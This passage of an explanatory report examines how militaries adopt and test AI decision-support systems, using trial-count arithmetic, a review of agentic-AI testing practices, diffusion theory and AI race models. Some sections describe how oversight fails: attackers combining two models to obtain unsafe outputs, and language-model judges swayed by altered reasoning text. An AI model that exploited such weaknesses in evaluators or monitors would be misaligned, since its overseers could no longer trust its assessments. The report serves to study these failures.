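# How catching-up militaries adopt AI decision-support systems, and how well they test them first

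## What is an AI decision-support system, and what does it take to verify one?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a military decision that a person formally makes. Armed forces use it to merge reports from many sensors into one picture, pick out possible targets, draft plans and forecast what an opponent will do next. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which US military headquarters around the world now use. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also cites Delta in Ukraine, Gospel and Lavender in Israel, and Chinese experiments at the strategic and tactical levels.

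Computers have advised commanders for decades. Many earlier systems followed rules that programmers had written by hand. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the current debate is about systems that learn statistical patterns from data, including large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a 20-person team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003. A military that trails the United States will want the same reduction in staff. But the comparison gives no error rate for either team, and a state can buy or copy this kind of software long before it learns how often the software is wrong. How to measure that is a technical question with fairly definite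 answers, some of them discouraging.

### From sensor to commander

Four jobs account for most of what these systems do:

- **Fusing sensor data:** the software takes in radar tracks, drone video, satellite images and written reports, and works out which of them concern the same object.
- **Nominating targets:** it flags objects or people as possible targets and usually ranks them.
- **Proposing courses of action:** it suggests which battery should fire, say, or which aircraft should carry which weapon.
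- **Forecasting events:** it estimates where enemy troops will move, or when a friendly unit will run out of ammunition.

Blanchard and Bruun use a coarser scheme (systems describe, predict or recommend) and add that one product may do any or all of these.

In a system built like Maven, a recommendation might start with a drone filming an object at the edge of a wood. The system takes in the video, the positions of friendly units, the weather and earlier intelligence on the area. An image-recognition model labels the object a howitzer, and the software matches it to a radar track from the night before. The howitzer appears on the screen of a fires officer, who directs artillery from corps headquarters, with a suggested priority and the friendly battery best placed to hit it. The officer looks, perhaps asks for another image, and approves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Maven then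 sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery automatically, through a direct link to the Army's existing fire-control software, so nobody has to retype coordinates.

The officer makes one decision, at the end, based on four results from the software: the shape is a howitzer, the radar track belongs to it, it is a higher priority than the other targets, and this battery is the right one to fire at it. Suppose, for illustration, that each result is right 95 per cent of the time and that the errors are independent. All four will then be right about 81 per cent of the time, although a test of the image model alone would show 95 per cent accuracy. The input data can also be wrong. US Army units report their ammunition stocks in regular returns that, according to the same brief, have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, so even a flawless algorithm using them could recommend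 a battery with no shells.

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. (It need not contain any AI; some classifications include landmines.) According to Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, a decision-support system may propose a target or a course of action, but a human operator still makes the final decision. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in the attack, whereas decision-support systems can be used at every stage, though they regard the use of these systems in setting goals as more aspiration than fact for now.

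An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, someone still has to believe it and act on it. Some equipment can work either way, depending on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Human control can also weaken without a change of setting, if officers come to approve nearly everything on the screen. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias. A proper test of a decision-support system therefore has to cover the officer and the software together, which makes it harder, in this respect, than testing a weapon that runs alone.

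### What testers mean by "verified"

Engineers use "verification" in a narrower sense than most people, to mean checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it. Suppose a contract requires software that finds 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles in daylight satellite images. An engineer with a labelled set of daylight images can verify that in an afternoon. The software may still fail validation because the brigade that receives it fights mostly at night, or because its commander needed to know which vehicles were decoys. The most direct way to validate a system is operational testing, in which ordinary soldiers use it under realistic conditions, ideally in a trial run by people independent of the developer.

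All of this depends on someone having said what the system is for. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, an earlier report for commanders, therefore begins its framework with the question of whether a system's scope is well defined and understood.

A test result alone does not determine whether a military fields a system, meaning gives it to units for real operations. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three activities: testing produces data, evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, and an authority that usually sits outside the test organisation then decides, weighing that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. A ministry can therefore field a system on thin evidence without anyone having hidden anything, for example because it decided that the need outweighed the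 doubt. Militaries that field a system early often don't know how well it works, but early fielding alone does not prove this.

An assurance case should connect a test to a decision. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the argument that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the claim is that the software finds howitzers in snow-covered woodland well enough to direct artillery, and the evidence is several hundred correct results from a desert range. The argument has to include reasons to believe that desert results carry over to snow. If nobody writes it down, readers of the test report tend to assume, charitably, that the results carry over. Richard and colleagues are mainly concerned with this unexamined step from evidence to claim.

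To call a system "unverified", in the everyday sense, can mean any of three things, and they call for different remedies.

- **Nobody has ever tested it.** The remedy is a test. From outside, however, such a system looks exactly like one whose results a ministry keeps secret, so silence in the public record is weak evidence of recklessness.
- **Somebody tested it under unrepresentative conditions.** The terrain, the enemy or the users differed from those the system will meet. More testing of the same kind adds nothing here.
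- **Somebody tested it properly, and then it changed.** The developer retrained the model, or a unit connected a new data source. The old results now describe a different system.

Unrepresentative test conditions are the hardest of these problems to fix. Lindsay observes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI depends on plentiful data and many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable. The scarcity of wars also makes testing difficult. A delivery company can check its routing software against yesterday's deliveries, but a military at peace has to rely on exercises, simulations and wars fought by others. It must also account for an enemy who will study the system and try to fool it.

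### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of the cases put to it, and that trials are independent of one another. The chance of running n trials without a single failure is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, because a system as bad as p would then survive the test at most one time in twenty. Solving for n gives

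n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. (Dividing three by the tolerated rate gives nearly the same answer.)

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials, one version, one condition | Per year, if the model changes monthly | One version, 72 separate conditions |
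|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 348 | 2,088 |
| 5% | 59 | 708 | 4,248 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 | 21,528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 | 215,640 |

The 299 trials are enough only if the system never fails in them. A test that allows one failure needs 473. Even a system that beats the requirement can fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the 1 per cent allowed, gets through 299 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. Someone also has to define failure before the trials begin. Missing a howitzer and labelling a school bus as a howitzer are different errors with different consequences, so each needs its own claim and its own trials.

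Testing is still worthwhile despite these numbers, because a modest claim needs few trials. If the staff the software would assist get a fifth of their identifications wrong, 14 trials without a failure are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the software does better. The formula counts only evidence from trials, so knowledge of how a system works can also justify a smaller test.

The number of trials needed rises quickly once the system starts to change. If the developer replaces the model every month, and nobody can show that the new version behaves like the old one, the count restarts from zero each time. A unit that manages ten usable trials a day would complete the required 299 on the thirtieth day, about when the next model arrives. A unit that manages only 50 a month, all of them successful, can never show that the failure rate of the version it is using is much below 6 per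 cent.

Varying the conditions also multiplies the number of trials needed. Four kinds of terrain, three of weather, day or night, and three levels of enemy jamming make 72 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent in each takes 299 trials per combination, or 21,528 in all. Spreading 299 trials over all 72 supports a claim about the average failure rate, if the conditions occur in war in the same proportions as in the test. But each combination gets only about four trials, and four successes in, say, a snowstorm at night under heavy jamming rule out only failure rates above 53 per cent. More efficient test designs cover the interactions among a few factors at a time. These work if serious faults arise from small combinations of factors, a premise that Richard and colleagues describe as unvalidated for the newest systems.

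Test runs may also not be independent. If the scenario largely determines whether the system fails, 300 runs on ten scenarios may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Every trial so far has had a right answer, as with the howitzer, where somebody can go and look. A plan to move a division across a river may have none. In software engineering, a test oracle is an independent standard for telling correct behaviour from incorrect, and lacking one is called the oracle problem. Experienced officers disagree about which plans are good. Nobody learns how a rejected plan would have gone, and a plan that succeeds may have succeeded by luck. Forecasts can be checked against whether the event happens, but the events that matter most are rare, and a warning can prompt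 a countermove that prevents the event. Testers cannot count failures without a way to judge the answers, so running more trials doesn't help.

Testers can still check parts of a plan, such as whether it sends a unit through a minefield or relies on fuel that isn't there. Some developers use a language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues review the evidence on such judges and conclude that they suit exploration and triage better than certification. On the first benchmark annotated by experts for testing these judges, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning altered the verdicts. In another experiment, changing the tested system's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of wrongly favourable verdicts by as much as 90 per cent.

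### A review of 240 testing practices

The arithmetic assumes a fixed system that takes a question and returns an answer, which describes newer systems poorly. In June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An agent works toward a goal over many steps, chooses which sources to consult and which software tools to use, and may keep a record of what it did in earlier sessions. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight when it announced the programme. Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could fulfil this kind of promise.

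The study screened 26 documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct practices for testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems. A practice counted only if the source gave enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage of the system's life and against what criterion. A dozen interviews in July and August 2026 supplied context. The study then identified what each method assumes about the system being tested, including an assumption only if the method's description stated or directly implied it. This produced eight assumptions in four groups, all of which are less reliable when the system is an AI agent.

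Three concern *specifiability*, or whether testers can describe the system well enough in advance to derive tests from the description. Established methods assume that behaviour falls into classes, so that one sample can stand for the rest of its class. But an agent that reassigns units might propose moving a maintenance company between rear areas and, in the same format, propose moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Testers can't judge one of these proposals from a sample of the other. The methods also assume that testers know the inputs, but an agent picks its own sources. Finally, they assume that the set of connected tools and databases stays fixed, but an agent's set can grow after certification.

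Three more concern *stability*. Repeated trials should be independent draws from one unchanging process, but an early variation in a long chain of steps affects the later steps, so two staffs who give the same planning agent the same problem may get different plans. Evidence should stay current until someone declares a change, but an agent with a memory changes without any declaration. In one of the review's scenarios, a system gives the officer coming on watch a picture that mixes its own earlier inferences with observations, without marking which are which. The objective should also stay fixed. When an agent reorders a commander's priorities, it may have taken in new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the output looks the same in both cases.

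*Composability* is the assumption that you can learn something about a whole system by testing its parts. The review cites an experiment in which attackers got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time from either model alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than use by military staff, but it shows that testing models separately guarantees little about how they behave together. *Supervisability* is the assumption that an operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to step in. The review identifies this problem but does not examine it, because the evidence would have to come from studies of human operators, which the review does not cover.

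For the first three groups, ten claims remain that are narrower than "this agent is reliable in command and control", which the documented methods cannot support. As the methods mature, they might show that an agent is trustworthy for one delimited role in a stated context, that evaluators can recognise a bad plan from its steps when the end result looks fine, and that software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they take effect. For stability, testers would try to separate real changes in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs, trace a change to its cause, and show that a correction reaches everything that depended on the error in time to matter. Where several agents work together, the claims concern how far the combined system departs from what tests of its parts predict, and whether testers can observe the messages between agents, trace a fault to its origin,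 and detect behaviour that appears only in combination. Some of this evidence can come only from systems already in service, so the authority has to set expiry dates on the evidence and keep renewing its decision to field the system.

The review's central finding is an inference from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods; nobody tried the methods on a military agent to see whether they failed. The review draws on public documents, so classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps, and its interviewees came through personal contacts. It also leaves out rule-based software, conventional machine learning and chatbots without memory, so it does not cover a simple image recogniser that spots howitzers. Stale evidence is still a problem for any system that a developer retrains. Within those limits the reasoning is careful, and the conclusion that broad claims go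 beyond the evidence seems hard to avoid.

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, calls for acquisition standards on reliability and monitorability. These would give a ministry grounds to refuse, before signing a contract, a system whose behaviour it cannot track after delivery. Whether a ministry is willing to refuse depends partly on how far behind other militaries it believes it is.

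### Leaders and catching-up states

The leader is the military that others treat as the benchmark, currently mainly the US military. A catching-up state is one whose military trails the leader in some capability and is trying to close the gap. Both labels apply to one capability at a time, since a state may lead in one and trail in another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that even in the US military, while the XVIII Airborne Corps was speeding up its artillery, air strikes were still planned on a 72-hour cycle whose basic timelines date from the Vietnam War, with much of the coordination done in Excel and PowerPoint. A rival that automated that cycle first would lead in air planning even if its artillery remained years behind.

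States can lead or trail in testing, as well as in the systems they test. A country at war sees every day whether its software finds targets such as howitzers, so it may have better evidence about a mediocre system than a richer country at peace has about an excellent one. The review of 240 practices can't show which states are ahead in testing, because its documents come mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. It does imply that a catching-up state that adopted the leader's published test procedures in full would adopt their gaps too.

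## Why do militaries copy the leading one, and what can they see of it?

Prussia borrowed heavily from French military organisation after Napoleon destroyed its army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. The French then copied the Prussians after Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1870. By the 1880s the two armies had been imitating each other for so long that it is hard to say which features came from which army. South American governments hired officers from both to modernise their own forces.

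Kenneth Waltz attributed military imitation to competition. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that no higher authority protects states, so each has to keep up with its rivals or risk losing to them. He expected competing states to imitate the most capable and inventive among them until their weapons, and even their strategies, looked much alike. *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (Resende-Santos, 2007) extended this school of thought, known as neorealism, into a full account of why countries imitate one another's military systems.

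On this account, copying is a sensible response to danger, so a state with a lot to lose should want the leader's testing as well as its software. A system that directs artillery at the wrong place can lose battles. But it takes a defeat to teach this, such as Prussia's at Jena, and defeats are rare. A ministry choosing planning software in peacetime has to rely on other people's reports.

Sociologists have a less flattering explanation. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so similar, and argued that they can do so without becoming any more efficient. They described three processes:

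- **Coercive:** an organisation conforms because others that it depends on demand it. An ally that supplies the ammunition can also set conditions about the software.
- **Mimetic:** an organisation that is unsure what works copies one that seems successful.
- **Normative:** professionals who have had the same training bring the same methods wherever they work.

DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations grow more alike when they depend on others, when their staff are professionalised, and when their goals are unclear and their technology is poorly understood. The last condition applies strongly to AI decision-support systems. Military planning problems have no agreed right answer, and hardly anyone in a defence ministry can explain why a language model ranks one plan above another.

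The three processes should affect testing differently, though this is an inference that DiMaggio and Powell did not examine. Coercion may encourage testing if an ally refuses to connect its networks to unchecked software. Professional training may do the same if a country's test engineers learned from the same manuals as the leader's. Mimetic copying is more worrying, because a military that imitates the visible features of a successful one has no particular reason to copy the testing it may not see. Theo Farrell found something similar in the Irish Army after independence. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, summarises the finding as showing that militaries often mimic the form of more powerful ones even when doing so is against their interest.

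When a state buys AI decision-support software, outsiders can't tell from the purchase alone whether it fears falling behind its rivals or mainly wants to look modern. Its other spending could perhaps show which. A state that wants the capability should also be spending on test ranges, labelled data and evaluators, which it wouldn't need just to look modern.

### Adoption capacity and the aircraft carrier

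A military may want to copy an innovation but be unable to. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which he set out in a 2010 book and later adapted to AI, explains this ability with two variables. *Financial intensity* is what the innovation costs, which depends on the price of each unit and on whether a commercial market already exists for the underlying technology. *Organisational capital* is a military's ability to change itself as much as the innovation requires. The innovation requires a lot of change if it disrupts the military's view of its purpose or lowers the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

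If an innovation is merely expensive, we would expect only rich states to adopt it. If it requires a military to reorganise, even a rich and powerful state may fail to adopt it and be overtaken by a rival with less to unlearn.

His main example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. Britain had the money, the ships and a head start, but being the best in the world at using battleships held it back. Its admirals had spent their careers on battleships, so at first they valued carriers almost entirely as a source of spotter planes for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, worked out that a carrier was a mobile airfield that could strike on its own, and this changed naval warfare.

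Carrier operations were hard to copy even after everybody knew what carriers were best used for. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. China's navy had been working on them for about twenty years when Horowitz wrote, and he judged that it was only just starting to become competent. A navy has to run the ship, launch and recover the aircraft, and coordinate both with the rest of the fleet at the same time. A photograph of a carrier doesn't show how to do that. It also doesn't show what the ship is best used for, which the Royal Navy missed even though it had carriers of its own.

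Horowitz concedes that explanations based on a military's culture risk being circular, since it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt something until it has tried. Explanations based on organisational capital carry the same risk unless someone measures it in advance. He suggests some indicators that help, and expects change to be easier for militaries that are younger, spend more on research and define their task broadly. But his theory is mainly about who succeeds in adopting an innovation, and is less useful for understanding a military that adopts one badly and doesn't notice.

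### Is software easier to copy than a fighter?

Scholars of international relations used to assume that latecomers could catch up fairly easily by using research that others had paid for. This is usually called the "advantage of backwardness" (Gilli and Gilli 2019, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*). Gilli and Gilli argue that the advantage has largely gone, because weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany managed to build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China was struggling to bring its fighters up to the American standard.

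Part of the reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't fully write down. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Another part is precision. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to a critic, they point out that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine. Ruling out a failure rate that high takes thousands of trials, which a spy does not acquire by stealing the engine's drawings.

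*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) reasonably objects that non-proliferation treaties exist because technical barriers are not high enough on their own, and that export controls and patents prevent some of the copying that Gilli and Gilli say complexity prevents. Gilli and Gilli also say little about the arms trade. A state that can't build a system may be able to buy it, and several have acquired decision-support software this way.

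AI models can spread much faster than military hardware such as aircraft carriers. Many decision-support systems are built around a model that began as a commercial product, and some developers publish "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Horowitz anticipated much of this. He noted that training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing hardware, but running the finished one takes far less, and that once it exists it spreads like any other software. In an interview he conducted for his publication ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider estimated offhand that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was about three months behind its American rivals, though he was referring to models in general rather than military systems.

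So the model is easy to get. The rest of the system is not, as the example of the howitzer at the edge of a wood shows. Suppose a catching-up army downloads a good image-recognition model. It then needs:

- **Data.** The model has to learn what the enemy's artillery looks like through this army's own drones, in its own terrain and weather. In 2018 Horowitz saw no substitute for data from the real world, though artificial data showed some promise.
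- **Integration.** Somebody has to connect the model to the radar tracks, the positions of friendly units, the ammunition returns and the guns. Software that coordinates a whole operation may have no civilian counterpart to copy from. Image recognition does have one, but the military version still needs protection against jamming, hacking and deliberate deception.
- **Trained staff.** The army needs officers who understand both operations and algorithms, and a promotion system that doesn't punish them for it. It also needs people who can check the quality and reliability of the software, which Horowitz expects even leading militaries to find difficult.

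*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives the example of the car, which needed roads, repair shops and petrol stations to replace the horse. Economists call such things complements, and they explain why the same technology gives its owners such different results. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country got access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the Prussians were the first to work out how to use them together.

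Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore still holds, with a change. The working system is still hard to copy, even though the component inside it has become easy to copy. The difficulty depends on what the system is used for. Horowitz thought that Project Maven, the American programme for analysing drone video, would be fairly easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's status. Battle-management software requires much more of an organisation. If he is right, tools that find targets should spread quickly, while tools that propose plans should spread more slowly or be adopted in name only.

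Software seems worse than the fighter in one respect, because a bad copy is harder to spot. A badly copied jet engine tends to fail visibly, on the test stand or in the air, whereas a language model connected to the wrong data still writes a fluent plan. And because the software is cheap, price no longer keeps out militaries that lack the organisation to use it. An army that lacks both the money and the competence a navy needs to put a carrier into service can still have software recommending targets by the end of the year.

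Horowitz writes that operators will use AI applications only if these are at least as effective or reliable as the existing options. This is reassuring only if operators can tell, and in a military that has not measured how well its software or its staff perform, they will be judging by impressions.

### Learning from one's own wars and from other people's

A military can learn what works by fighting or by watching others fight. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, also distinguished between single-loop and double-loop learning. In *single-loop* learning, people correct an error without questioning their aims, as when a brigade's software keeps missing howitzers in snow and the brigade has the model retrained on winter images. In *double-loop* learning, they question the aims too, as when the brigade asks whether killing howitzers faster is helping to hold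 the river line. Verification mostly belongs to single-loop learning because it takes the specification as given, while validation at least leaves room for double-loop learning.

A military watching from abroad gets only a number, while a brigade learning from its own operations has the raw video, knows how tired the operators were, and can sometimes send somebody to look at the wreckage.

Hit rates from Ukraine show how a figure can mislead militaries elsewhere. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider that elite Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets up to 70 or 75 per cent of the time and average pilots perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. With AI guiding the drone over the last stretch, the rate is above 80 per cent after about half an hour of training. (This software steers a weapon and does not advise a commander, but figures about decision support spread in the same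 way.) Joshi's figures come from people at the front and companies in the business, not from a controlled trial, though they may well be right. He added that on the stretch of the Donbas he had in mind, anything that moves is going to be a Russian military vehicle, so there is no school bus to hit by mistake. He was much more worried about dense cities. The 80 per cent rate therefore partly reflects conditions in the Donbas, and a planner in another country would be wrong to attribute it to the software alone.

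Distance from the fighting can still be useful. People who are losing friends to enemy artillery understandably want software that finds artillery faster, and may not ask whether that is the right thing to want. An outsider can question it more easily because it has less invested in the answer, as the Americans and Japanese had less invested in the battleship.

A military can learn more about a war it isn't fighting by partnering with one of the armies in it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) states that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already have a working network for exchanging knowledge, and that AI capabilities tested in battle are already spreading. Some of the exchange is clear, since Russia fires Iran's Shahed drones at Ukraine. It is much less clear whether the four also share what they learn about decision-support software. Partners in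 such a network might share airframes, tactics, software or test results, but they would learn how often a system fails only from the test results.

The same paper's probability ratings, however, express confidence about the direction of an effect, not its size. Kempkey and colleagues also observe that human skill, but not knowledge of AI, has so far moved from conflict zones to armed groups. Their observation doesn't cover these four governments, but it is a reason not to read too much into the word "network".

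If the exchange does involve people (advisers, visiting engineers, officers attached to one another's headquarters), it could pass on the tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli say does not spread. An Iranian engineer who had sat beside a Russian operator for a month would know things about the software that aren't in any brochure. But a government that hopes to sell a system to its partner has a strong reason not to mention the system's failures. Until better evidence appears, it seems reasonable to believe that the four states exchange weapons and some experience of using them, and to leave open whether they tell each other honestly how well their AI works.

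### The parts that don't show

States can use satellite photographs to track a rival's progress in building an aircraft carrier. Horowitz points out that nothing comparable exists for AI, and he expects states to assume the worst about their rivals as a result. He gives the example of the American Reaper drone, which is flown by a pilot on the ground. A version flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside.

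Horowitz added, speaking to Schneider some years later after working at the Pentagon, that making a technical breakthrough is not the same as a government adopting it. An outsider who reads about a breakthrough and assumes that the leading military's headquarters already use it will overestimate that military and feel a stronger urge to copy it.

Outsiders usually see contracts, announcements, the number of targets struck, and claims about speed and savings in staff, like the one about Maven. They seldom see test records, how long the operators trained, or the versions that were tried and discarded. Even a military with nothing shameful to hide has reason to keep test reports secret, because they list the conditions under which a system fails, and an enemy could use that information.

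Suppose the leader develops ten tools, its testers reject seven, and it announces the other three. An observer who counts announcements sees three tools out of three succeed, and concludes that this kind of software generally works. If the observer's own country then develops ten tools of similar quality but has nobody to reject the bad ones, it fields all ten, though only three are any good. The observer saw the leader's software but not the seven rejections that also contributed to its record.

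A catching-up state may therefore copy the tool without the testing. This is an inference from public information. To establish it, someone would have to compare the copiers' test programmes with the leader's, and most of those records are secret on both sides.

A copier might, however, imitate only the three tools that the leader kept, and so benefit from the leader's testing without repeating it. This is another example of the advantage of backwardness. The benefit lasts as long as the copy stays close to the original and does the same job under similar conditions. But the copier almost certainly must retrain the model on its own data and connect its own sensors, and then the leader's results no longer apply.

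The leader's testing is also partly visible. Richard and colleagues worked from public documents, and anyone else can read how the leader and its allies say they test. A copier that lacks methods can adopt the published ones, and a catching-up state may have its own testing tradition or effective spies. The test results are what stay hidden. The inference therefore holds better for results than for procedures, and a ministry that skips testing can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know how to test.

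### States that study failures, or decline to copy

Imitation is one option among several. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of Horowitz's 2010 book in an Emirati military magazine, lists the others: a state can offset or counter the innovation, find allies, or drift towards neutrality. Offsetting a decision-support system might mean feeding it bad data. Inflatable howitzers, jammed radar and false radio traffic all cost less than a rival system, and if they work, the leader's software produces wrong answers faster. A state that takes this route has to study how such systems fail, and may end up knowing more about their errors than a state that bought one.

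The same state can offset its rivals' strengths at one time and emulate them at another. *From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol, 2022) traces this shift in Russia. Attempts at reform in 1992, 1997 and 2003 changed little, but the reform that began in 2008, the largest since the creation of the Red Army in 1918, was carried out. Russia had powerful rivals throughout this period, so competition alone can't explain why only the fourth attempt worked.

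Other states can also learn from the leader's failures, some of which are very public. The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles, never got beyond research. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* treats it as a better guide to military AI than science fiction, because everything that had to surround the automation proved so frustrating. The software engineer David Parnas, one of the initiative's best-known critics, resigned from an advisory panel in 1985. He argued in print, where any defence ministry could read him, that nobody could trust the software, partly because nobody could test it under realistic conditions.

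But a visible failure can mislead as easily as a visible success. The US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance, saying the organisation that would have had to buy the drone didn't want the disruption it could have caused. A foreign analyst might instead have concluded that the technology didn't work.

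## Does being behind make a state test less?

A ministry that trails its rivals could cut testing to catch up. It could also let the leader make the serious mistakes first and buy later. Researchers have mostly studied this choice with mathematical models of races, in which competitors give up safety to gain speed. None of these models is about decision-support software, and their predictions about how a laggard behaves conflict.

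### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of a race, in which teams compete to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the safety level the winner chose. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

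A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus *enmity* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a military, "safety" naturally corresponds to time spent testing.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the laggard 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be −0.1. The laggard could then win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is worth almost 0.7 to it, compared with 0.4 if the leader won. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until the laggard no longer gains by undercutting it. Armstrong and colleagues show that this happens when the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity, here 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. To win, the laggard would then have to go below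 0.2, which is worth no more to it than the 0.2 it gets by losing (0.4 × 0.5), so the leader wins with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model and also worked out what the laggard chooses, which is the leader's safety multiplied by 1 minus enmity. With enmity at 0.6, the results are:

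| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 75% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0% |

For the leader, the danger is a rival close behind. A comfortable lead lets it be careful, and a shrinking lead makes it hurry.

The laggard chooses less safety than the leader however large the gap between them, which fits the suspicion that catching-up states test less. But it becomes more careful as it falls further behind, because it has less chance of winning by skimping on safety. Its choice never causes the disaster, since it never gets to use what it builds, so all of the danger comes from the leader's reaction to it.

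### What each side knows about the other

The example assumes that both teams can see the gap. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability but not their rival's. With two teams, each then chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 plus enmity, capped at 1 (complete safety). At an enmity of 0.6, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.56, one with 0.6 chooses 0.38, and one with 0.3 chooses 0.19. Weaker teams choose less safety because cutting it harms a team only when it would have won anyway, and a weak team seldom wins.

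When capabilities are secret, weakness does lead to less safety. Military AI is probably closer to this case, since satellite photographs can't show how good a rival's software is.

The total risk also depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.6, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give an average chance of disaster of 17 per cent when neither team knows either capability, 58 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 48 per cent when both capabilities are public.

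Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that the higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. How much more likely depends on how *decisive* the race is. A lead of 0.1 in score gives a 65 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 6, and more than 99 per cent at 50. When a small lead barely improves the chance of winning, neither side has much reason to give up safety for it. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Slightly better planning software rarely decides a war, which is a reason to expect less corner-cutting with decision aids than the two-team example suggests.

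A state can also believe it is behind when it is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how the US Air Force concluded in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, partly because Soviet leaders had exaggerated. The United States rushed to catch up, and when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

They compare this with three other cases. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite set off a close race, South Africa's hidden nuclear programme did not, and most states publicly known to be far behind in nuclear weapons have chosen not to race. The four cases illustrate the theory well enough, but there is only one for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information. They also show much more about how hard states raced than about which tests they skipped.

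### Laggards that wait, and laggards that gamble

Unlike the teams in the models so far, the two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) can postpone their decision. Each state gradually learns about a technology and keeps deciding whether to use it now or wait until it understands the risks better.

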